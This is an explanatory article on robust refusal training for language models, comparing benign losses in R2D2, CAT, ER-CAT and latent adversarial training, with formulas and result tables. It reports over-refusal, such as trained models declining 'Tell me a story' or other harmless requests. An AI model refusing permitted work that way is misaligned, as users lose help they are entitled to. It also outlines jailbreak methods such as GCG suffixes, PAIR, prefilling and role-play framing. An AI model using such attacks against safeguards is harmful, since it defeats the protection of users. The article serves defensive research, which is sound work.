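# Benign-data losses in robust refusal training: keeping language models useful while training them against jailbreaks

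## Why training against jailbreaks needs harmless examples

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to answer requests but decline harmful ones, such as a request for help writing malware. Refusal training teaches a model to decline, usually by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call the result a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and refuses to carry it out.

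Users can often get around that mechanism with a jailbreak. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt that wraps a harmful request in a framing such as role-play or a hypothetical scenario to bypass refusal training. When a jailbreak works, the model no longer refuses, even though the intent of the request is the same. Robust refusal training is fine-tuning that aims to keep the model refusing harmful requests under such attacks.

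A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) notes that such a model would be perfectly harmless and completely useless. Most methods therefore train on harmless requests alongside harmful ones.

### Adversarial training

Robust refusal training borrows its basic scheme from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

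$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ the source of the examples and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The attacker may add any change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, for instance changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice. For each example, the attacker picks the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible. Training chooses the parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses over the data as small as possible.

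In practice this becomes two loops. The inner loop holds the model fixed and searches for an attack. The outer loop updates the model to lower its loss on the attacked input. The next search runs against the updated model, so the attacks change as the model does.

With a language model the attacker wants something more specific than a mistake. In the version that Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, set out, the inner loop looks for the altered prompt that makes one particular harmful answer most probable. The outer loop then applies a refusal loss, the part of the objective that rewards safe behaviour on harmful requests. It often has two halves: a toward loss, which raises the probability of a refusal, and an away loss, which lowers the probability of the harmful answer. In R2D2, the training method that Mazeika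 and colleagues introduced, the two halves add up to

$$L_{\text{refusal}} = -\log f_\theta(r \mid x') \;-\; \log\big(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x')\big)$$

where $x'$ is the attacked prompt, $r$ a fixed sentence of refusal, $t$ the harmful answer, and $f_\theta$ the probability that the model gives to each.

The data also differ. Training data for an image classifier contain every class, so a classifier that labels everything a cat does badly on the dogs. In a set of harmful prompts, the correct response is always to refuse, so a model that refuses everything does well.

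### The model that refuses everything

Suppose a model replies to every prompt with the refusal $r$. Then $f_\theta(r \mid x')$ is 1 and $f_\theta(t \mid x')$ is 0, so both logarithms are zero and the refusal loss is zero, its minimum. A stronger attack in the inner loop cannot raise the loss, because the reply does not depend on the prompt. A model that refuses harmful requests under any disguise and answers all others also has zero loss. The refusal loss is therefore the same for both models, although the first is useless. Training probably reaches the useless model more easily, since a model that always refuses does not need to recognise disguised requests.

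A benign loss breaks the tie by adding a second term to the objective, computed on examples where the model's behaviour should stay the same. In its simplest form, this term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of a good answer.

Suppose two models each give a refusal probability 0.99 on a harmful request, so each has a toward loss of about 0.01. Both models are then asked for a bread recipe. The first refuses everything and gives the opening token of a helpful answer probability 0.01, so its benign loss on that token is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. The second refuses only harmful requests and gives the same token probability 0.5, which is reasonable when a good answer could begin in several ways, so its benign loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. The two models' total losses differ by about 3.9, all of it from the benign loss.

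R2D2 includes such a term. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, its developers found the term necessary to avoid a model that refuses all prompts.

The same problem arises when training uses rewards instead of written answers. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both attacker and defender. They proved that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its play, the defender responds safely to every prompt. But they assume that a bare refusal always earns a reward of zero, which counts as safe, so a defender that always refuses also satisfies the safety condition. To prevent this in practice, they made half of the 26,000 starting prompts harmless and had the attacker rewrite these to look suspicious. The defender loses reward whenever it refuses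 one of these rewritten prompts.

OpenAI followed similar logic in training a production model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial training for GPT-5.6, mostly against prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material such as a web page or an email so that the model will obey them. The model should ignore the hidden instructions and complete the original task, so a model that gives up has failed.

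Some developers leave harmless prompts out of training. *CHASE* (2026) trains only on roughly 1,600 harmful prompts, on the grounds that the original model already handles harmless queries well. Its algorithm learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Answers to harmless prompts all score about 0.8, so the algorithm can learn almost nothing from them. The method also freezes the original parameters and trains only a small added module, relying on the frozen parameters to preserve helpfulness.

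The first argument holds at the start of training. If the model later began refusing harmless requests, their rewards would drop and the differences would return, but this would be detectable only if the training set contained such requests. Freezing parameters limits how the model can change, but the added module still alters its output on every prompt, so its answers to harmless requests could still change.

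### Lost capability and over-refusal

Refusing everything is the extreme case. Short of it, robust refusal training can damage a model in two ways. Lost capability means that the model knows less, reasons less well or writes poorer answers. Over-refusal means that it declines a harmless request which it could have answered. Researchers track these, and the robustness they are trading against, with a handful of measures:

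- Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests on which an attack gets the model to comply. Lower is better.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The score is the percentage of correct answers.
- MT-Bench is a set of short conversations that test general knowledge and conversational ability. Another language model grades the replies from 1 to 10.
- AlpacaEval is a set of everyday instructions. The score is a win rate, the percentage of cases in which a judging model prefers the tested model's answer to a reference model's.
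- XSTest compliance is the share of 250 safe but dangerous-sounding prompts that a model answers, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. A further 200 unsafe prompts catch models that comply with anything.

Attack success rate and XSTest compliance both measure whether a model tries to answer, regardless of the answer's quality. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do what the attacker wants, even if the code it writes does not work. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate. MMLU mostly measures competence. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores depend on both willingness and competence, because refusals and bad answers both receive poor grades.

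Adversarial training can make a model refuse harmless requests without reducing its capabilities. Xhonneux and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained with R2D2 and found an MMLU score of 61.7, slightly above the 60.3 of Zephyr-7B, a comparable model without the adversarial training. Yet the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of 40 plainly harmless requests, all of which Zephyr answered. It could still write stories, but it refused "Tell me a story" and complied only when the user asked whether it could please tell one.

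Their own method, CAT, had the opposite effect on a small model, Gemma-2B. After training, the model still answered all 40 harmless requests and refused only 5 of 5,700 MMLU questions, but its MT-Bench score fell from 5.76 to 4.64. Since the model refused so few questions, the drop probably came from poorer answers.

Both of those models were trained with a benign loss. Fu and Wang (2026) also used one when they trained six models with CAT in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, with the same harmless conversations for all six. The AlpacaEval win rate of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 91.14% to 77.07%, while that of Mistral-7B fell from 90.96% to 15.76%. We can't tell from win rates how much of each drop is due to refusals and how much to bad writing, but a benign loss that roughly preserves one model's usefulness can fail badly on another.

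Liu and colleagues' self-play experiments come closest to showing that each kind of damage needs its own remedy. After Qwen2.5-14B was trained by self-play that included harmless prompts, its XSTest compliance rose slightly, from 0.956 to 0.971, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 36.91% to 20.99%. When the researchers added ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 of the original model's answers to harmless prompts, the win rate recovered to 38.09% and compliance was 0.963.

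The reward explains much of the loss of quality. It depends on whether a response is harmful and whether it is a refusal, but does not measure how good the answer is, so a dull reply to a harmless question gets the same reward as an excellent one. Format also contributed, since self-play without the private reasoning step that the method normally requires kept a win rate of 37.73%.

Harmless examples can also fail to prevent over-refusal. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a defender against a separate attacker model, including harmless prompts and favoring the more compliant answers to them. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks still fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Other tests did not show this loss. MMLU barely moved, from 69.3 to 69.1, scores on a test of answer quality rose, and compliance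 on XSTest rose from 84.4% to 88.0%.

A benign loss on written answers can miss this pattern because it mostly measures how well the model continues an answer and barely measures whether the model would start one. During training, the model receives the correct answer so far and predicts the next token. Given the first few words of the bread recipe, even a model that would never have begun the recipe may predict the rest of it well. If the two models in the earlier example differ only on the first token of a 200-token answer, the gap of 3.9 on that token shrinks to an average of 0.02 per token over the whole answer.

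### Three choices

Most methods of robust refusal training fit one template:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{refusal}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{benign}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

The form of the benign loss, $L_{\text{benign}}$, determines what counts as unchanged behaviour. The loss can reward the model for reproducing written answers, or penalise it for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy from before the training. The penalty can apply to differences in next-token probabilities or in hidden states, the vectors that the model computes inside its layers.

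The retain set, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$, contains the examples on which training computes that loss. Many methods use general conversations, few of which are borderline between harmless and harmful. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) combines 4,500 general instructions with 200 prompts from XSTest. These prompts make up only about 4% of the harmless data, but the paper treats them as critical for discouraging shortcuts such as refusing every input that contains certain tokens.

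The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the benign loss counts relative to the refusal loss. If $\lambda$ is zero, a model that refuses everything is again among the best solutions. If $\lambda$ is very large, training changes the model very little, and most jailbreaks that worked before will still work. The proportion of harmless to harmful examples in the training data acts as a second weight, so two methods with the same $\lambda$ can balance the two losses quite differently.

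## Training on written answers to harmless requests

The simplest benign loss rewards a model for reproducing answers that already exist. Take a harmless prompt $u$ and a reference answer made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The loss is the average cross-entropy over the answer:

$$L_{\text{benign}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln f_\theta(y_t \mid u, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term is the $-\ln p$ from the bread recipe example. Developers use the same loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the step that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, so papers often call it the SFT loss. The SFT loss needs only a file of conversations, whereas a penalty for moving away from the original model also needs that model's predictions.

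R2D2 and CAT, both from 2024, compute this loss on nearly the same conversations, but for different purposes. R2D2 starts from a base model and uses the loss to train it to act as an assistant. CAT starts from models that already have this training, so the loss serves to preserve their usefulness.

### R2D2

R2D2 trains against GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps adjusting the string to make a chosen harmful answer more probable. According to Mazeika and colleagues, one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Their training run uses 8 attacked prompts in each of 500 updates, so generating all 4,000 attacks from scratch would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

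They instead keep a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training and improve it a little at a time. Each entry in the pool pairs an attack prompt with the harmful answer that the attacker wants. One iteration has five steps:

1. The algorithm draws 8 entries from the pool at random.
2. GCG takes five search steps on each of the 8 prompts, working against the current model.
3. On the improved prompts, the algorithm computes the away loss and the toward loss.
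4. On conversations from UltraChat, a large set of synthetic instructional dialogues, it computes the SFT loss.
5. It adds the three losses without weights and updates the model to reduce the sum:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{away}} + L_{\text{toward}} + L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Every 50 iterations, the algorithm also resets a random 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run takes 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Each place in the pool receives about 110 GCG steps in total, compared with the 500 that Fu and Wang allow for a single attack when they test a finished model.

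The away loss is close to zero when the harmful answer is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1, so it has a strong effect only when an attack is working. The toward loss is also close to zero once the model refuses reliably. The SFT loss never gets close to zero, because a good answer can be worded in many ways and no model can predict the exact wording. So the SFT loss probably makes up most of the total late in training, even without a larger weight.

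The published settings don't include the number of UltraChat conversations in each update. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 224 harmless examples for every 32 harmful ones in the released code, and 2,000 iterations, which is four times the published number.

The training worked very well against GCG, the attack it used. GCG succeeded on 69.5% of harmful requests against Zephyr-7B, a model built from the same base, and on 5.5% against the R2D2 model. Across all the attacks that Mazeika and colleagues tried, the average success rate was 62.7% against Zephyr-7B and 19.1% against R2D2. Of the models they tested, only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat had lower averages than R2D2.

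The success rates of attacks that look less like GCG fell much less. PAIR and TAP both use a second language model to rewrite the request until it works. PAIR's success rate fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, and TAP's from 66.5% to 60.8%. The model remained vulnerable to both attacks, but it had not collapsed into refusing everything, since every attack would then have failed.

R2D2's refusals also depended on the form of the request. Without an attack, it complied with 1% of short, self-contained harmful requests but 48% of those that came with a supporting document. Zephyr complied with more than 80% of both kinds. R2D2 seems to have mostly learned to refuse short commands, which would also explain why it refused "Tell me a story".

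### What the MT-Bench scores leave open

The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that adversarial training can greatly improve robustness "while preserving general performance".

The comparison is weak evidence about the benign loss. R2D2 started from Mistral 7B base, a raw text predictor, and learned conversation from the UltraChat dataset, while Mistral's own Instruct model learned from different data. The half-point gap could come from the refusal training, the difference in data, or both.

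Zephyr-7B, which scored 7.34, is a closer comparison in one respect, because R2D2 reuses its supervised training code. But Zephyr was then also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Mazeika and colleagues note that R2D2 omits this stage, so the gap of 1.34 points reflects both the loss from refusal training and the absence of DPO.

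Two further runs would have separated these effects. Training the base model on UltraChat alone, with no away or toward loss, would have shown how much the refusal training reduces utility. Running R2D2 without the SFT loss would have shown how much utility that loss preserves. The paper reports neither run and says only that the SFT loss is there to preserve the model's utility. Xhonneux and colleagues make the stronger claim that R2D2's developers found the loss necessary, which is very plausible, but they give no figures for it.

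Even the run without the SFT loss would be hard to interpret, because the base model had never learned to follow instructions and, without UltraChat, would have had no helpfulness as an assistant to lose. R2D2 is evidence that a model can learn to be an assistant and to refuse under attack at the same time. CAT is the better test of whether the SFT loss also protects skills that a model already has.

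### CAT

A language model first converts each token of a prompt into a vector called an embedding. CAT (continuous adversarial training) attacks these vectors directly. For a harmful prompt $x$ with embeddings $E(x)$, the attacker adds a small vector, of length at most $\epsilon$, to each embedding to make the harmful answer $t$ as probable as possible. Because embeddings can change by arbitrarily small amounts, the attacker can follow the gradient, the direction in which the harmful answer's probability rises fastest. GCG, by contrast, has to try out whole tokens one after another.

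CAT needs only ten gradient steps per attack, so it takes far less compute than R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model for R2D2 to update one attack, compared with 20 for CAT. Over a complete training run, they count about 166 million passes for R2D2 and 234,000 for CAT, a factor of roughly 700.

The objective has the same three parts as R2D2's:

$$L_{\text{total}} = -\alpha_t \log f_\theta(r \mid E(x)+\delta) \;+\; \alpha_a \log f_\theta(t \mid E(x)+\delta) \;-\; \alpha_u \log f_\theta(y \mid u)$$

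The first term is the toward loss, where $r$ is the fixed refusal. The second is the away loss, which takes a different form from R2D2's. Training caps both losses. The third term is cross-entropy on UltraChat200k, a version of UltraChat with 200,000 conversations, with no attack on the prompts. The weights $\alpha_t$, $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_u$ are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the data contain seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

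Xhonneux and colleagues applied CAT to five models that could already follow instructions. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. A user cannot type a slightly altered embedding, so the main question was whether resistance to embedding attacks would carry over to text attacks. The table shows each score before and after training. The attack success rates come from 40 harmful requests, and "harmless answered" is the share of 40 plainly harmless requests that the model answered.

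| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless answered (%) | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5 → 65 | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 |
| Gemma-2B | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100 → 100 | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100 → 100 | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 60.3 → 56.7 | 7.28 → 5.51 | 100 → 99 | 75 → 5 | 87.5 → 10 |
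| Llama-2-7B | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5 → 95 | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 |

Resistance carried over to GCG on every model, but resistance to PAIR varied widely. Zephyr became much harder to attack with PAIR, while Phi-3-Mini did not improve.

The benign loss preserved knowledge better than answer quality. No model lost more than 3.6 points on MMLU, but all five scored lower on MT-Bench, and Zephyr lost nearly a quarter of its score. Refusals may explain part of the drop for Phi-3-Mini, which stopped answering about a third of the 40 harmless requests. They are unlikely to explain the drop for Mistral, which, like Gemma, still answered all of them.

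Gemma's score also fell from 71.4 to 60.5 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The test compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers, so the model doesn't write a reply and can't refuse. Gemma had therefore lost some ability to pick the right answer, even though seven-eighths of its training data were harmless.

Cutting every training example off after 256 tokens, less than a page of text, may have worsened the drop in answer quality. The benign loss therefore rarely covered the later parts of long answers or the later turns of a conversation, and MT-Bench tests both. Nobody has tested whether a longer limit would help.

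### CAT's cost in 2026 work

The six models that Fu and Wang trained with CAT lost much more. Their AlpacaEval win rates are against Davinci003, an old OpenAI model, so 50% means the two models' answers are equally good. The table gives all six results alongside those for ER-CAT, Fu and Wang's modified version of CAT.

| Model | Original win rate (%) | After CAT (%) | After ER-CAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
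| Vicuna-7B | 76.86 | 36.66 | 65.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.96 | 15.76 | 29.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.70 | 67.51 | 65.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.99 | 45.71 | 29.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.14 | 77.07 | 74.06 |
| Gemma-2B | 63.96 | 41.75 | 40.37 |

The average win rate fell from about 83% to 47%. All six models started out better than Davinci003, and after CAT four of them were worse.

This happened under settings that look gentler than the original ones. Training lasted 60 iterations instead of 780, with the same seven-to-one ratio of harmless to harmful data and looser caps on the refusal losses, which Fu and Wang chose to protect usefulness. They also trained different parts of the models, including the embeddings, and used newer versions of some models, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, the modest losses in usefulness reported in 2024 clearly do not hold for CAT in general.

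The damage was also out of proportion to the robustness gained. CAT reduced GCG's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 11.2% to 3.4%, a drop of about 8 points, but the model's win rate fell by 40 points. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell by 14 points, while GCG's success rate against it fell by 51.

### A theory of why CAT works

Fu and Wang also give the first theoretical explanation of why training on altered embeddings protects a model against attacks written as text. They base it on the theory of in-context learning, which describes how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

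In this setting, the prompt contains $N$ worked examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of a linear regression problem, followed by a query $x_q$. A transformer with a single, simplified attention layer has to predict the answer $y_q$. During training, an attacker may shift the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the attacker instead shifts the last $M$ inputs themselves by up to $\rho$, much as GCG adds tokens to the end of a prompt.

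The exact training problem is too hard to solve, so Fu and Wang replace its loss with a simpler one that is never smaller. They then prove that the trained model's error under attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

Here $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. Because the training radius $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator, training against larger shifts in the embeddings lowers the upper bound on the error an attacker can cause by changing the inputs.

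The theorem is about robustness, and its setting has no equivalent of a benign loss. It also has no refusals, because the right answer to the query is the same with or without an attack. A real model trained with CAT has to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, which causes the conflict between robustness and usefulness.

The mathematics does allow a counterpart to the model that refuses everything, namely a model that always predicts zero. Such a model is perfectly robust, since no attack can change its output, but useless. The formula for the trained model's prediction includes the inverse of a matrix that grows with $\epsilon^2$, so if the embedding matrix stays fixed, increasing $\epsilon$ shrinks every prediction towards zero. The bound does not rule this model out, because the constant term at the end of the proof is the average squared size of the correct answers, which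 is, up to a constant factor, the error of always predicting zero.

The theory explains why a larger radius should make a model more robust, but it doesn't rule out the model also becoming less useful. Fu and Wang's experiments on Vicuna-7B are consistent with this, since the win rate under CAT fell rapidly as they raised the radius from 0 to 0.1.

The bound is smallest when none of the embedding matrix's singular values is very large or very small, so ER-CAT adds a penalty on their spread. In the table, ER-CAT's win rate is 28 points higher than CAT's on Vicuna and 13 points higher on Mistral, but 16 points lower on Llama-3.1 and slightly lower on the other three models. On Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, ER-CAT mostly improved robustness rather than the win rate.

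Even the gains on Vicuna and Mistral are hard to attribute to the penalty. The ER-CAT runs also cut the weight on the refusal losses from 0.5 to 0.1, which made the benign loss count five times as much relative to them. That change alone could explain much of the improvement. Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 but reported no run that used the lower weight without the penalty.

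### The pull towards the dataset's answers

Cross-entropy has a limitation that no choice of weight removes. It rewards a model for matching the dataset, and the dataset's answers may differ from the ones the model would have given. Write $q$ for the probabilities with which different answers to a prompt occur in the dataset. The average loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[-\ln f_\theta(y \mid u)\big] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, f_\theta)$$

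The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the dataset's answers are, and training cannot change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the dataset's, and is zero only when the two are the same. The loss is therefore lowest for a model that answers like the dataset, regardless of how the original model answered.

Suppose a model opens its answer to a question with a direct statement 70% of the time and with a polite preamble 30% of the time. In the dataset, 10% of answers open directly and 90% open with the preamble. Before any training, the model's average loss on this choice is $-0.1\ln 0.7 - 0.9\ln 0.3 \approx 1.12$. If the model learns to match the dataset's proportions, the loss falls to about 0.33. Training on the benign loss therefore changes the model's behaviour even when refusal training has done no damage to repair.

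This pull helped R2D2, because its base model had not been trained as an assistant and UltraChat supplied that training. It can harm a finished assistant. UltraChat dates from 2023, and a model that has since had better training may write better answers than the ones it is learning to copy. Xhonneux and colleagues list this risk among CAT's limitations, writing that the harmless dataset "may shift the predictions of the model on unrelated tasks".

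CAT's benign loss may have undone much of what DPO had added to Zephyr. Zephyr's developers first trained it on UltraChat and then improved it with DPO. CAT trained it on UltraChat again, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.28 to 5.51. In the same tests, the R2D2 model, which was trained on UltraChat but never had DPO, scored 5.74, so CAT may have returned Zephyr to roughly the level that UltraChat alone produces. But both models also went through refusal training, which could have lowered both scores regardless of the benign data.

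Copying UltraChat's answers cannot fully explain why models become less useful under CAT. In Fu and Wang's experiments, Mistral and Qwen2.5 trained on the same UltraChat conversations. If copying them were enough to make answers as bad as Mistral's, Qwen2.5's answers should have been much worse than they were.

A direct test would run CAT twice on the same prompts, once with UltraChat's answers and once with the original model's. In the second run $q$ would be the original model's own probabilities, so the benign loss would be lowest when the model had not changed. Neither paper on CAT reports this experiment. The nearest evidence is from Liu and colleagues' self-play training, where fine-tuning on the original model's answers restored a win rate that had fallen by almost half. They did not try answers from another source, so the result doesn't show whether a model's own answers work better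 than others.

Training on the model's own answers also preserves its faults. If the original model wrongly refuses some harmless prompts, the benign loss will train the model to keep refusing them unless someone filters out those refusals first.

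## Staying close to the original model

A benign loss can take the original model as its standard instead of a file of written answers. It compares the next-token probabilities of the model in training with those of the frozen reference model, and grows as they move apart. For a harmless prompt $u$ and an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the usual form of this KL penalty is

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid u, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \,\|\, f_\theta(\cdot \mid u, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\big)$$

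where $\theta_0$ stands for the reference model's parameters. The answer only supplies the text after which both models make their predictions. If the two models agree on every token, the penalty is zero, even if both consider the answer's actual words unlikely.

### Targeted latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of benign loss with latent adversarial training (LAT). LAT attacks the hidden states of later layers, whereas CAT attacks a prompt's embeddings. Models represent more abstract features in those layers, so the researchers hoped that training against such attacks would remove the source of a harmful behaviour, not just block one wording of the request.

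One round of training has four steps:

1. For a harmful request $x$, the attacker adds vectors $\delta$ to the hidden states of the prompt's tokens at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Each layer has its own limit on the length of these vectors.
2. The attacker adjusts the vectors by gradient descent to make a harmful answer $t$ more probable and a refusal $r$ less probable.
3. With the vectors still in place, training updates the model to lower the defence loss.
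4. With the vectors removed, training computes the benign loss on conversations from UltraChat.

The defence loss is R2D2's refusal loss with the attack moved inside the model.

"Targeted" means that the attacker aims for a specific harmful answer. In earlier versions of LAT, the attacker only tried to make the good answer less likely. For their jailbreak tests, Sheshadri and colleagues used models that were also trained against attacks on the embeddings, which combined LAT with CAT's approach.

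For Llama-2-7B, the benign loss was cross-entropy on UltraChat's answers. For Llama-3-8B, it was a KL penalty on the same dataset.

### The two losses on a single token

Suppose a user asks how to kill a Linux process, which is a harmless request despite the word "kill". The original model begins its answer with "Use" 70% of the time, "Open" 20% and "Sorry" 10%. The dataset's answer begins with "Open".

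A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of a loss measures how fast the loss rises as each logit increases, and training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss. For cross-entropy, the gradient is the model's current probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the dataset's token and 0 for the others. The gradient of the KL penalty subtracts the original model's probabilities instead of that vector.

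Now suppose that the refusal loss raises the probability of "Sorry" to 0.55 and halves the other two.

| | "Use" | "Open" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Cross-entropy gradient at the start | 0.70 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| KL gradient at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probabilities after the refusal loss has acted | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Cross-entropy gradient then | 0.35 | −0.90 | 0.55 |
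| KL gradient then | −0.35 | −0.10 | 0.45 |

At the start of training, cross-entropy already lowers the probability of "Use", the model's most likely opening, although training has not yet damaged the model. The KL penalty has no effect until the model's predictions differ from those of the original model.

After the refusal loss has acted, cross-entropy and the KL penalty both push "Sorry" down, cross-entropy slightly harder. Cross-entropy also pushes "Use" down, although that token has already lost half its probability, while the KL penalty pushes it back up. Acting alone, the KL penalty would restore the original probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, whereas cross-entropy on this one answer would keep raising the probability of "Open" until the model always began with it.

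The KL penalty avoids training the model towards the dataset's style, but it also preserves the original model's 10% chance of refusing a harmless question. Cross-entropy on a helpful answer would train that refusal away. A developer who wants the new model to refuse fewer harmless requests than the original needs something other than a KL penalty.

If the answers come from the original model, the cross-entropy loss and the KL penalty have the same gradient on average. Out of ten such answers, about seven would begin with "Use", two with "Open" and one with "Sorry", and the average of their cross-entropy gradients would equal the KL gradient. The KL penalty gives the same gradient from a single prompt, without sampling noise. The equivalence is exact only for the first token of an answer. After that, a KL penalty on UltraChat compares the models partway through UltraChat's answers, which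 the original model might never have written.

The KL penalty also barely penalizes small changes. If the probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.1 to 0.109, and the other tokens shrink in proportion, the penalty is about 0.0004. If it rises to 0.55 instead, the penalty is about 0.45, so a shift 50 times as large makes the penalty about 1,000 times as large. The refusal loss can therefore always move the model a little, and training settles where the gradients of the refusal loss and the penalty balance.

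### What LAT preserved

The KL-trained Llama-3 model lost little on the tests that Sheshadri and colleagues ran. Its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, its score on a single-turn version of MT-Bench from 8.39 to 8.29, and its compliance with harmless requests from 100% to 99.8%. GPT-4 wrote the harmless requests to resemble the harmful ones in style, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for standard phrases. The success rate of GCG attacks fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, fell from 48.8% to 6.8%.

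Refusal training with the same KL penalty but no attacks left MMLU at 63.9%, so the 2.5-point loss seems to come from training against the attacks.

Llama-2, trained with cross-entropy, went from 97.6% compliance to 96.2%. The researchers compared it with two other defences on the same model, with these results:

- R2D2 lowered MMLU from 46.4% to 44.1%, single-turn MT-Bench from 6.33 to 5.69 and compliance to 93.8%.
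- Refusal training with attacks on the embeddings alone lowered MMLU to 44.8%, MT-Bench to 6.22 and compliance to 94.4%.

LAT did better than both on two of the three measures, including compliance, and needed less than a seven-hundredth of R2D2's passes through the model. Unlike the original R2D2 model, which started from a raw text predictor, this one started from a finished assistant, so its losses give a cleaner measure of how much the training reduces the model's usefulness.

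Sheshadri and colleagues say that the KL approach generally gave better performance. Their published results can't establish this, because every Llama-2 run used cross-entropy and every Llama-3 run used KL, so any difference could come from the loss or from the model. Even refusal training without attacks lowered Llama-2's compliance by 4 points but didn't lower Llama-3's. KL could explain this difference, but Llama-3 may also be harder to push into refusing harmless requests.

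*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) describes a related defence that uses KL penalties throughout, with the original model as the standard for both harmful and harmless requests. The trained model is trained to respond to a disguised harmful request the way the original responds to a paired request that the original handles safely.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) later tested LAT on the same two models and found much more damage. Llama-3's MMLU score was again 61.3%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4% to 45.8%. Llama-2 did far worse, with its accuracy on harmless prompts falling from 78% to 13% and its MT-Bench score from 6.32 to 1.89.

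Small changes in next-token probabilities may explain why GSM8K fell so much further than MMLU. An MMLU answer is a single letter, while a GSM8K solution takes many steps. If the changes gave each token a 1% chance of derailing the solution, a 100-token solution would fail 63% of the time. UltraChat may also contain too little mathematics for the penalty to protect that skill.

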